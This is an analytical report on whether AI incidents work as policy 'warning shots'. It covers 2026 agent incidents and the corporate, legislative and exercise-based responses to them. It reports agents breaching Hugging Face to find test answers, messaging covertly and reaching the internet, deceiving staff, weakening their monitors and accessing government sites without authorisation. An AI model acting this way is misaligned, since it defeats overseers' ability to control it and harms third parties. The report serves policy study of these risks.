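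The model also assumes that a warning changes beliefs about how much damage an unsafe system would do. People may learn more from a real incident about π, the chance that the system is safe. If both players lowered that estimate from 0.6 to 0.3, the advantage of leading in the example would fall from 55 to 25. It would still be positive, but an incident that showed a design was almost certain to fail could remove it. But the model may understate the pressure to race, because a follower with no share of the prize gets a payoff of zero when the rival's system is safe, while a government might regard a rival's victory as a serious loss.

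Liability would change the incentives because only the leader would pay it. If an unsafe system cost its developer an extra 137.5 in the example, the advantage of leading would disappear. In general, the liability has to be twice D for the leader to account fully for the damage to both players. Nobody could post that much money against a global catastrophe, so liability is better suited to disasters that people survive. The study proposes that developers deposit money beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy a system without independent certification. A government could enforce this penalty before a disaster, unlike the liability in the study's equations, which applies only if the system proves unsafe.

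The other remedy is to share the gains. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 46 per cent of the prize before leading stopped being worthwhile. Promising rivals a small share of the profits would therefore change little if the prize were this large compared with the cost of deployment. Governments might agree to such terms after an alarming enough incident, but they would have to trust the winner to honour them.

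### What has made responses last

A permanent office makes someone responsible for remembering past disasters. Severe floods hit Peru's Piura region in 1998 and 2017. Between the two, Peru founded two national disaster bodies, both in 2011, forecasts improved, and aid groups ran evacuation exercises. The 2017 flood killed 159 people, compared with 366 in 1998, even though the region's population had grown. The river's peak flow was about 18 per cent smaller in 2017, which explains only part of the fall in deaths. North Carolina created a drought council in 2003. Exceptional drought covered about 65 per cent of the state in 2007–2009, more than twice the share in 2000–2003, but crop losses rose by only about 8 per cent.

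A programme is easier to abolish if no law requires it. The Bush administration could end Project Impact, the American programme for reducing local disaster risks, partly because Congress had never given it a mandate. But a legal requirement does little without enforcement. American law requires flood insurance for new homes with federally backed mortgages in high-risk areas, yet Gallagher notes that the authorities do not widely enforce the rule. He suggests multi-year contracts or automatic renewal to preserve the higher level of cover after a flood. Under either, people would stay insured unless they chose to give up their cover.

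Funding needs similar protection. NASA's asteroid telescope advanced only after planetary defence had its own budget line. A separate line spares a safety project from competing with science missions, though it doesn't guarantee enough money.

Organised advocates help to protect the other three. Seismologists and engineers kept earthquake safety on the agenda between disasters, whereas Project Impact and the White House's 2021 pandemic plan had too few supporters to defend them. These are selected cases, and advocates may gather around programmes that were already secure. Still, probably few others would object when a government quietly cuts a programme meant to prevent disasters.

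A response can also last after it no longer fits the danger. In December 2001 a passenger tried to blow up an airliner with explosives hidden in his shoes. American airports made most passengers take off their shoes for screening from 2006 until July 2025, long after attackers had tried other methods. The Montreal Protocol has lasted even longer, but governments have repeatedly tightened its limits as the evidence changed.

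## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the responses to them

Governments began to treat AI as a possible source of catastrophe after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development. That November, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI's risks. European legislators added rules on general-purpose models to an AI law they had been considering since 2021, and several countries set up institutes to test advanced models.

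None of this created binding commitments between governments. The Bletchley declaration had no legal force, and work on the one binding treaty of those years, a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights, had started before ChatGPT appeared. The American institute still exists, but the government has renamed it twice. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump wants officials to call AI "super intelligence". In its briefing *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how changes in the center's staff and leadership have affected its capacity and independence.

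The incidents of 2026 are a better test of the argument for warning shots than ChatGPT, because they involved AI agents doing things their developers had tried to prevent.

### What the agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing hacking tests broke into Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, apparently in search of the test's answers. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards for the tests, but had meant to isolate the test environment from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that 1,206 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Muncaster reports that over 700 of them took part in the attack.

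OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In May, agents running on the same model found a way to leave one another messages and reach the internet. On 5 July the company opened a security investigation that happened to wipe the messages, but the investigators didn't know the agents were using them to communicate. By 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse had given a similar warning before Three Mile Island, but the two plants belonged to different companies, whereas OpenAI needed only to learn from its own incidents.

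Outsiders have not fully examined this failure. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to review only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis therefore covers the attack but not most of the weeks in which OpenAI might have prevented it. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, the President appointed a commission that was free to criticise both the industry and its regulator.

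Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) lists Google, Anthropic and Meta among the developers that confirmed in September that their models had escaped from test environments, in some cases into live systems. On 23 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access in June to a government portal for health insurance statistics. The incident happened before the Hugging Face attack, but the public learned of it two months after the attack. Days later OpenAI disclosed incidents involving American federal agencies.

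More disclosures followed in October. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, and avoided a fee for voter data on a Georgia state website. On 20 October OpenAI reported that agents doing internal coding work had tried to deceive staff and weaken the systems that monitored them.

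OpenAI's October report is probably the most important evidence about the greater danger, although it got less attention than the July attack on Hugging Face. Critics could point out that OpenAI had told the models to hack in the July case. In the October case, nobody had given the coding agents such a task, yet they acted against the people overseeing them. Carlsmith hoped to see this kind of behaviour early, in systems that people can still correct. The report doesn't show that the agents wanted power, and OpenAI caught them.

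The total number of incidents is uncertain. Fladgate cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents went beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out and how serious each case was.

### How companies and governments responded

| Date in 2026 | Response | Kind |
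|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Two members of the House introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed law |
| 9 September | OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national safety rules | Company appeal |
| 9 September | California sets up certification for independent AI evaluators | State law |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for a slowdown | Company appeal |
| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Company action |
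| 25 September | The United States announces a channel with China for AI incidents | Diplomatic arrangement |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Company action |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord at the White House | Voluntary commitment |
| 4 October | President Trump names the head of a Super Intelligence Force | Government task force |
| By 15 October | The Federal Trade Commission demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Use of existing law |
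| 16 October | Three federal agencies publish ten practices for handling incidents | Voluntary guidance |

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed permanent access to AI companies for outside evaluators, common safety standards for the companies, and co-ordination with other governments, including authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and matched Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but did not commit to admitting evaluators, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that companies already had good reasons to move at a safe pace. Employees of AI companies also signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

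Co-ordination soon raised concerns under competition law. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption so that companies could agree on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition regulator, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted exemptions while lobbying for new rules. Four subscribers to AI chatbots filed a proposed class action claiming that the slowdown was itself an illegal agreement between competitors. Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down can protect the leading companies as well as the public. But without some legal way to co-ordinate, each company has to decide alone whether to slow down and let its rivals get ahead.

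The White House accord calls for four layers of control, described in Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Companies would monitor their models during training and use, internal teams would check that the monitoring works, outside auditors would check both, and an independent board committee would review the audits and make sure the company fixes any problems. This would address part of what went wrong at OpenAI, where staff didn't know what the agents were doing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism and does not appear to apply to the wider industry.

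The ten practices are more specific. The agencies urge developers to limit which tools and networks AI agents can use during training and testing, and to keep monitoring systems out of the agents' reach. Both recommendations closely match the incidents, but developers are free to ignore the advice. The Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, is to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

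### What the incidents caused

Some of these responses clearly came from the incidents. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsors presented it two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's pause followed its agents' intrusions into government websites. The federal practices deal specifically with incidents during training and testing, so it's hard to imagine them taking the same form without the summer's events.

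Other measures were already under way before the attack on Hugging Face. On 6 July, Illinois's governor signed a law requiring AI developers to undergo independent audits. The audits will be annual and begin in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules. California's law requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents took effect in January 2026, and a New York law on advanced AI takes effect in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, dates from June, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would require incident reports and independent audits, and allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

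Researchers had also prepared for incidents like these. In May, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. In the resulting report, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added society's ability to withstand AI failures as a main area of work and set out ten principles for managing agents, such as giving them as few permissions as possible. They also judged that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If so, the summer's failures resulted more from companies' incentives than from a lack of technical knowledge.

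The remaining responses had mixed causes. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack, but also the prospect of AI systems improving themselves. Axios reported that the FTC had begun its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, although the commission later demanded information about such incidents. A bipartisan group of senators was negotiating a safety bill in September, and people close to the talks said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had left with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes both these talks and the wider concern about companies losing control of their models.

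Coxon's resignation may have had so much influence partly because the incidents had made his warning believable. If so, neither the resignation nor the incidents should get all the credit. An insider making the same claim a year earlier would have had fewer examples to point to, and without an insider to interpret it, an attack might have remained a story about computer security.

Polls can't show how much the incidents changed public opinion. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In an exit poll at the November elections for Congress, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the question combined AI with data centres, and many of these voters may never have heard of Hugging Face. Voters were also deciding on more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, and WilmerHale notes that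 candidates campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots as well.

### Eight conditions for an effective warning

A framework published in 2026 by researchers who want an immediate halt to the development of more capable AI lists eight conditions for an effective warning shot:

1. Likely: the event could plausibly happen.
2. Timely: it happens early enough for people to prevent the worst.
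3. Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
4. Sudden: it happens quickly, so that people don't gradually get used to it.
5. Unexpected: it surprises people enough to make them re-examine their beliefs.
6. Attributed: people see AI as the cause, whether or not it was.
7. Backlash: it turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more.
8. Response available: a workable policy exists and has well-placed supporters, and easier policies have already failed.

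The researchers applied the first seven conditions to several imagined events, but left out the eighth because it depends more on politics than on the event. The next table summarises their judgements about two of these events and includes an assessment of the Hugging Face attack against the same conditions.

| Condition | Hugging Face attack | Pandemic caused with AI's help | AI-assisted attack on infrastructure |
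|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Met: it happened | Plausible | Met: hackers already attack infrastructure |
| Timely | Unknown | Doubtful | Probably met |
| Visceral | Partly met | Met | Met |
| Sudden | Met | Met | Doubtful: people may get used to attacks |
| Unexpected | Partly met | Met | Doubtful |
| Attributed | Met | Doubtful | Probably met |
| Backlash | Partly met | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Response available | Partly met | Not judged | Not judged |

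The Hugging Face attack had little noticeable effect on ordinary people. Kumari reports in *Decoded* that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and some credentials, and that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. Hundreds of agents calling themselves a "swarm" made a vivid story, but nobody lost electricity or money from a bank account. The framework makes a similar comparison between two earlier cyberattacks. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid was more technically advanced, but the attack on the Colonial Pipeline made a deeper impression because Americans had to queue for petrol.

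Specialists had expected something like the July attack. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting". The scale of co-operation between agents was more surprising, though the public learned of it only in August.

AI was indisputably involved, which is all the sixth condition requires, but responsibility is disputed. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel objects that talk of a model "going rogue" shifts blame from the company to its product. Cris Thomas, a security specialist quoted by Muncaster, points out that humans designed the experiment, lowered the safeguards and let it continue. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) argues that the panic was unjustified because the agents were poorly restricted and followed a logical path to an outside server.

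These criticisms are fair to the extent that OpenAI could have prevented the attack, but they don't make the event reassuring. A company with some of the world's leading AI specialists failed to restrict its own agents properly, and less careful organisations will soon run equally capable agents. Even if the problem is human negligence, the incident is still a useful warning.

Backlash is the hardest condition to judge, because people drew opposite lessons from the same event. When Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests as if they came from an attacker, so the team used a Chinese model instead. A reader could conclude that defenders need more capable AI with fewer restrictions. Bolt (2026) reports in *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* that the company's chief executive,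 Clément Delangue, didn't want a new regulator and thinks existing laws on hacking are probably sufficient.

A pandemic would be far more frightening, but the researchers doubt that anyone could trace it to AI. Investigators still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen designed with AI's help might look natural. An AI company's records of incriminating conversations might help investigators, but only if the company had kept them, could connect them to the outbreak and chose to share them. A careful attacker could spread the work across several accounts or use a model that nobody monitors. People might also want more AI after a pandemic, to develop vaccines.

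The researchers think AI's role would be easier to establish in attacks on infrastructure. They expect any backlash would most likely turn into demand for AI to defend against such attacks, although severe enough harm might change that. People might instead direct their anger at the attacker. If a hostile state cut off a country's electricity during a crisis, the country's citizens would be thinking about that state rather than the company whose model it had used. Hackers disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, and investigators had not confirmed whether the hackers used AI. The incident had much less influence on the debate over AI than the one at Hugging Face.

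The Hugging Face attack was easy to attribute because it started inside an AI company that had records of its agents' actions and chose to publish an account. The company could also stop the attack relatively soon, which kept the harm small. Incidents that begin in tests may therefore often be easy to trace but not very frightening. The worst cases of misuse are frightening, but it is hard to find out who was responsible. If this pattern holds, few events will meet all eight conditions.

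The framework has two drawbacks as a test. Because it includes backlash, which is a response to an event, it comes close to defining a warning shot by its effect. It also assumes that opposition to AI development is the right response. Someone who thinks better security would be enough could count the Hugging Face attack as a successful warning even if AI stayed as popular as before.

### Congress before and after the election

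Before the election, Congress debated several bills on AI safety but passed none. In mid-September the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills that month. In October Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for much technology policy, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

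In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to establish what happened when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, and to advise Congress. The caucus could ask the questions about May and June that OpenAI left out of the outside review, but it would need a committee's help to compel an answer.

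A larger majority does not guarantee a law. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* points out that any bill has to survive a veto by a president who wants light regulation. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Even without a veto, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which would require at least four Republicans.

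Supporters of regulation also disagree about what they want. Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a ban on superintelligence. The Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and leave stricter state laws in force. She may proceed without her Republican co-author. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an early December Associated Press article carried by WPXI, found no consensus on which ideas might become law.

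Anthropic has circulated its own draft. Outside evaluators would have to report imminent risks within 72 hours. The government could ask a court to block a model only if the model posed an immediate and predictable danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing $1 billion in damage. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's. Critics called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds. The Cato Institute favours a clear threshold because officials with more discretion could shut down models whose content they disliked.

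Both sides of this dispute overlook that a rule of this kind would do little in response to a warning shot. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Officials might have argued that it revealed an imminent risk of something worse, but a judge could easily have disagreed. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power also requires an imminent catastrophe, and the AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order a shutdown only after certain catastrophic incidents. Congress would need to rely on the bills' other provisions, such as audits and mandatory incident reports, to act on small failures before they became large ones.

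### Whether the incidents worked

The companies' responses are one argument that the warnings worked. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models about nine weeks after it disclosed the attack, and then gave up a major release. The heads of four leading developers publicly supported a slowdown for the first time. The events of autumn 2026 fit well with Rohin Shah's expectation in 2022 that warning shots would work mainly by persuading companies and researchers. OpenAI also asked Congress for compulsory rules, including independent assessments and tests before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). All of this happened without any deaths, which supports the view that a disaster isn't necessary to prompt action.

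Sceptics can reply that the companies still control nearly all of the response. OpenAI paused voluntarily and can resume when it chooses. In October it dismissed three employees, one of whom believed it had fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. The New York Times reported in September that, to keep releases on schedule, OpenAI's executives had brushed aside staff warnings about poor oversight of testing. In a document for prospective buyers of its shares, Anthropic said in October that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Trump dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax". By early December, Congress had passed no safety law in response to the incidents.

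The channel with China is equally limited. It could help the two governments avoid misreading an incident, but it doesn't restrict what either country builds. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which drafted two conventions within months of Chernobyl, and both governments want to win the competition.

An incident on 20 September is better evidence about readiness than any of the statements. According to Fladgate, an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours, until engineers stopped it by hand. The Hugging Face attack two months earlier had given every developer reason to be careful. Politicians were proposing to make kill switches compulsory at a time when at least one kill switch didn't work. The failure may have led to better equipment.

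The incidents have therefore changed what people discuss much more than what anyone can do in an emergency, which so far favours the sceptics' view. But it is too early to settle the argument. Congress took about seventeen months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, even though the subject was narrower and it had already debated bills for years. The same delay after OpenAI's disclosure would mean a law in December 2027. If the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will be about 19 times as long by then as it was at the time of the disclosure.

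## Waiting for a warning shot, staging one, or preparing for one

The AI agent incidents of 2026 killed nobody, and some people have concluded that governments will act only after something worse. A few hope for it, though they seldom say so in public under their own names. Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, writes that she can't count how often people on her side have told her to hope for warning shots, and other campaigners report similar conversations. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that the head of a leading AI company told him a Chernobyl-scale disaster was the best case, because governments would not regulate AI without one.

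### Hoping for a disaster

The case for hoping for a warning shot depends on how it would change the risk of human extinction, and nobody knows the size of that effect or even its direction. If a disaster killed 5,000 people but lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives on average, or 1 per cent of the world's population. But a disaster could also lead to the wrong law or speed up a race between rivals. If it raised the chance of extinction by one point, the same calculation would give 80 million lives lost.

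Elmore has two objections to hoping for a disaster. The first is moral. She is trying to prevent disasters, and she thinks it callous to wish for one because it would make her work easier. The second is that people who expect a disaster to persuade others can put off petitions, difficult conversations and the slow work of gaining allies in institutions. Yet a disaster would help their cause only if somebody had already done that work.

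Hoping for a disaster doesn't cause one, so the moral objection matters most when the hope affects what people do. An engineer might find a dangerous fault in an AI system and know that keeping quiet would lead to a useful scandal. If hoping for that scandal would stop her from reporting the fault, she is willing to let people die for political effect, and the public would be right to distrust her. The objection is much weaker against someone who expects failures anyway and hopes they happen early, in a laboratory, where they hurt nobody.

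One reader of Elmore's essay suggested hoping for windows of opportunity instead of warning shots, since a resignation or an election can open one without any deaths. He also thought that if attention comes in bursts, advocates should keep proposals in reserve and avoid damaging their credibility with claims that will sound reasonable only once people are alarmed. Elmore agreed, but replied that a movement that has laid no groundwork can't expect the public to adopt its account of an event overnight.

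### Whether governments need a disaster

One argument from 2026 is that governments can act on AI without a disaster first. A single AI incident could kill everyone, including politicians, and it might come without a smaller one before it. People who doubt that governments can act early usually cite hazards that politicians could neglect because their own lives weren't at stake. Some politicians may even have preferred to do nothing about those hazards until public anger forced them to act. Leaders who understood the danger from AI would treat it as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. On this view, the main obstacle is inattention, which harmless incidents and public statements can overcome.

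Nuclear weapons are the historical example. Governments recognised their power before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament, but they disagreed about the details.

This example supports only half of the argument. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and the American government eventually responded by building them. The disarmament proposals came in 1946, after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, and they failed. The treaty that banned most nuclear tests followed in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. Leaders can therefore understand a danger from physics alone, but fear for their own lives may make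 them race to build the technology if they fear a rival more.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, are also doubtful, at least about binding international rules. They think the United States and China put national advantage first, and that rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging, though they stress that they don't want a crisis.

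A reader of the 2026 argument objected that most people's beliefs about such matters are emotional, and that people change their minds when something vivid happens but learn little from history and even less from abstract predictions. This is probably truer of the public than of a head of government with scientific advisers. Roosevelt kept the bomb project secret, so he didn't have to persuade voters to accept a visible sacrifice. A law restricting a popular product would need much wider support.

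### The year 2000 problem

The effort to repair computers before the year 2000 is a good test of both views. To save memory, programmers had often stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 00 as 1900 and miscalculate a pension or stop working. The consultancy Gartner put the worldwide cost of finding and fixing these faults at between $300 billion and $600 billion. Companies and governments spent most of the money before 1 January 2000.

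This supports the claim that people act early to protect themselves, since a company that ignored the problem risked its own payroll and production. But companies also had concrete evidence of the danger. Tills at a Michigan grocer crashed when customers used credit cards that expired in 2000, and the grocer sued the supplier in 1997. Engineers could also produce the failure themselves by setting a clock forward. When Chrysler tried this at an assembly plant, the security system would let nobody in or out. Companies could therefore use forecasts to decide where to look, then run a cheap, harmless test to see what would happen.

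Very little went wrong on the day. One of the more serious failures was at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, where a computer miscalculated women's ages, so more than 150 of them got wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. People have argued ever since about whether the spending was necessary. Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin point out that countries which did much less, including Italy and South Korea, also had few problems. They think many organisations could have saved money by repairing systems as they failed. Defenders reply that those countries relied less on old custom-built software and benefited from products that others had already fixed and methods that others had already developed.

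The quiet new year can't settle the dispute, because little would have failed whether the repairs had worked or the danger had been exaggerated. The comparison between countries is better evidence. It suggests that some of the spending was wasteful, but not that banks and power companies could safely have done nothing. Anyone who prevents an AI disaster should also expect to be accused of exaggerating the danger.

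The year 2000 problem was also unusually easy to act on. It had a fixed deadline and a known fault and repair, and no company had to give up a profitable product. The response shows that large organisations can prepare before a disaster, but it is weak evidence that AI companies would accept limits on what they sell.

### Demonstrations instead of disasters

The reader who thought that a warning must be vivid added that it needn't be real, and suggested detailed scenarios, films and perhaps a video game. Fiction has occasionally influenced policy. In 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, and asked his most senior general whether that could happen. The general investigated and told Reagan that the problem was much worse than he thought. Reagan signed a directive on computer security the following year.

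A controlled demonstration can provide evidence as well as make a danger vivid. In 2007 engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator with a cyberattack that repeatedly disconnected it from the power grid and reconnected it out of step. The video showed that software could destroy heavy machinery, but not how easily a real attacker would get access.

Demonstrations with AI systems are easier to dismiss as contrived, because an AI system's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions and surroundings. The suspicion is sometimes justified. Suppose researchers try 50 different set-ups on a harmless system, and each has a 2 per cent chance of producing something that looks alarming. The chance that at least one does is

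1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

If researchers try several set-ups and publish only the alarming one, readers learn very little. A single set-up announced beforehand would produce a false alarm only 2 per cent of the time. Researchers can therefore make a demonstration more convincing by stating in advance what they will try and what result would worry them, publishing the failures, and letting a sceptic repeat the test. Tests can also make a system look too safe, since an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere.

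Real incidents draw this criticism too. People dismissed the attack on Hugging Face partly because OpenAI had told its models to hack. The attack also shows the risk of staging a demonstration, because it began as a test that OpenAI thought it had contained.

### An asteroid exercise and an AI exercise

Exercises avoid part of the problem because they test a response without anyone having to prove that the danger is real. On 2 and 3 April 2024, NASA, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the State Department held the fifth in a series of asteroid exercises that began in 2013. SciTechDaily reports that nearly 100 people took part, including planetary defence experts from other countries for the first time.

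The organisers told them that an asteroid had a 72 per cent chance of hitting the Earth on 12 July 2038. Popular Science's *What would we do if an asteroid slammed Earth* gives its diameter as 80 to 800 metres. At the same density and speed, the largest possible asteroid would strike with 1,000 times the energy of the smallest. The possible impact sites included heavily populated parts of North America, southern Europe and North Africa. The choice was harder because the asteroid had moved too close to the Sun for ground-based telescopes to observe it for the next seven months.

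Participants had to decide what to recommend despite this uncertainty, and how to work with other countries. The slides for NASA's *5th Interagency Planetary Defense Tabletop Exercise* (2024) set aside 45 minutes for a briefing to senior leaders. The main choice was between waiting for better observations, sending a spacecraft to fly past the asteroid, and starting work on a more expensive spacecraft that could stay with the asteroid and perhaps deflect it. Waiting seven months would use only 4 per cent of the time available, but a mission needs years of preparation. One participant expected Congress to tell them to wait, whatever they preferred.

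SpacePolicyOnline's *Tabletop Exercise Illuminates Gaps in Responding to Theoretical Asteroid Threats* (2024) reports that the organisers listed ten main gaps, including that neither the United States nor the international bodies had properly defined how to make the decision. NASA's *Quick-Look Report* (2024) adds that participants did not understand how much risk leaders would accept, and that agencies had little ability to launch a mission quickly. Governments also needed a better way to coordinate what they told the public. Lindley Johnson, NASA's former planetary defence officer, thought the largest gap was still that nobody knew where all the asteroids were.

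The missing decision process is the most revealing of these gaps, because the exercise exposed it even though the American government had already produced emergency protocols for asteroid threats in 2021 and a national preparedness strategy in 2023. Less than nine months after the exercise, astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, which was also due to fade from view before they could be sure of its path. If the risk had persisted, officials would probably still have had no agreed way to decide on a mission.

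*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar exercise for AI. The research organisation RAND ran it four times, with participants playing the American president's senior national security advisers. They faced a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped human control. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the agents themselves. Many thought that if the agents were responsible, the agents had already spread too far for any response to work. The participants' priorities were faster analysis of such attacks, more robust infrastructure and a detailed plan written beforehand.

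The exercise's designers chose a scenario in which rogue agents had already spread, so it is not evidence that such an attack is likely. But it did show that officials would need to establish the cause quickly and that they lacked the means to do so. Both would also be true of an ordinary cyberattack.

### Preparing to use a real incident

Most research on losing control of AI concerns prevention, and Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that very little of it addresses what to do once a system is operating outside human control. Some governments have taken an interest in how to respond. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should establish early warning and emergency response systems.

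An emergency plan needs a trigger. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) found no clear threshold in AI companies' safety frameworks at which losing control of a system should set off an emergency response. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that governments also lack working criteria for when to involve other countries. According to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), policy-makers have no shared, practical understanding of the term "loss of control", although a Californian law and a European code of practice both refer to it.

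The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a graded scale, much as astronomers grade asteroids. At level 5, control has broken down, corrective measures no longer work, and the harm is widespread. The lower levels are more useful for warning shots, and different levels should lead to different actions. A minor escape could require a report, a repeated one an investigation, and only a severe one a shutdown. If a single threshold triggers all three responses, legislators will probably set it high enough to justify a shutdown, and smaller incidents will fall below it.

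*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) describes how to define an incident before one occurs. Each developer would explain why it believes a new system poses no threat to national security. Any event that weakened one of the claims in that explanation would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to the government within 24 hours. For example, if a company had claimed that its agents could not reach the internet, even a harmless connection would count as an incident. The proposal ties these claims to deployment, so it would also have to cover internal tests to catch the warnings that OpenAI missed in May 2026.

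Companies may hide faults if their reports can be used against them. Researchers who met in Singapore in May 2026 argued that competing companies and countries would benefit from sharing incident reports, pointing to rival aircraft manufacturers, which already pool their accident data. Before 2000, the US Congress encouraged similar openness about the year 2000 problem by limiting the use of companies' statements in lawsuits. Such protection should cover honest reports without excusing any negligence that caused an incident. Investigators also need the power to preserve records. OpenAI, for example, erased some of its agents' messages before it understood what they were.

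Someone must have the authority to act on a report. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in 2025 that the UK government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. Under its proposals, which Gevao summarises in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, ministers could demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models during an emergency. The government would also test the country's response regularly, with leading AI companies taking part. TIME suggests that other countries with limited jurisdiction could copy the approach, but they could do little about a model running on servers abroad.

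A government could abuse these powers by declaring an emergency to silence a company or a service it disliked. Wilkinson and colleagues want the triggers defined in advance and subject to democratic accountability. A short time limit and quick court review would also help.

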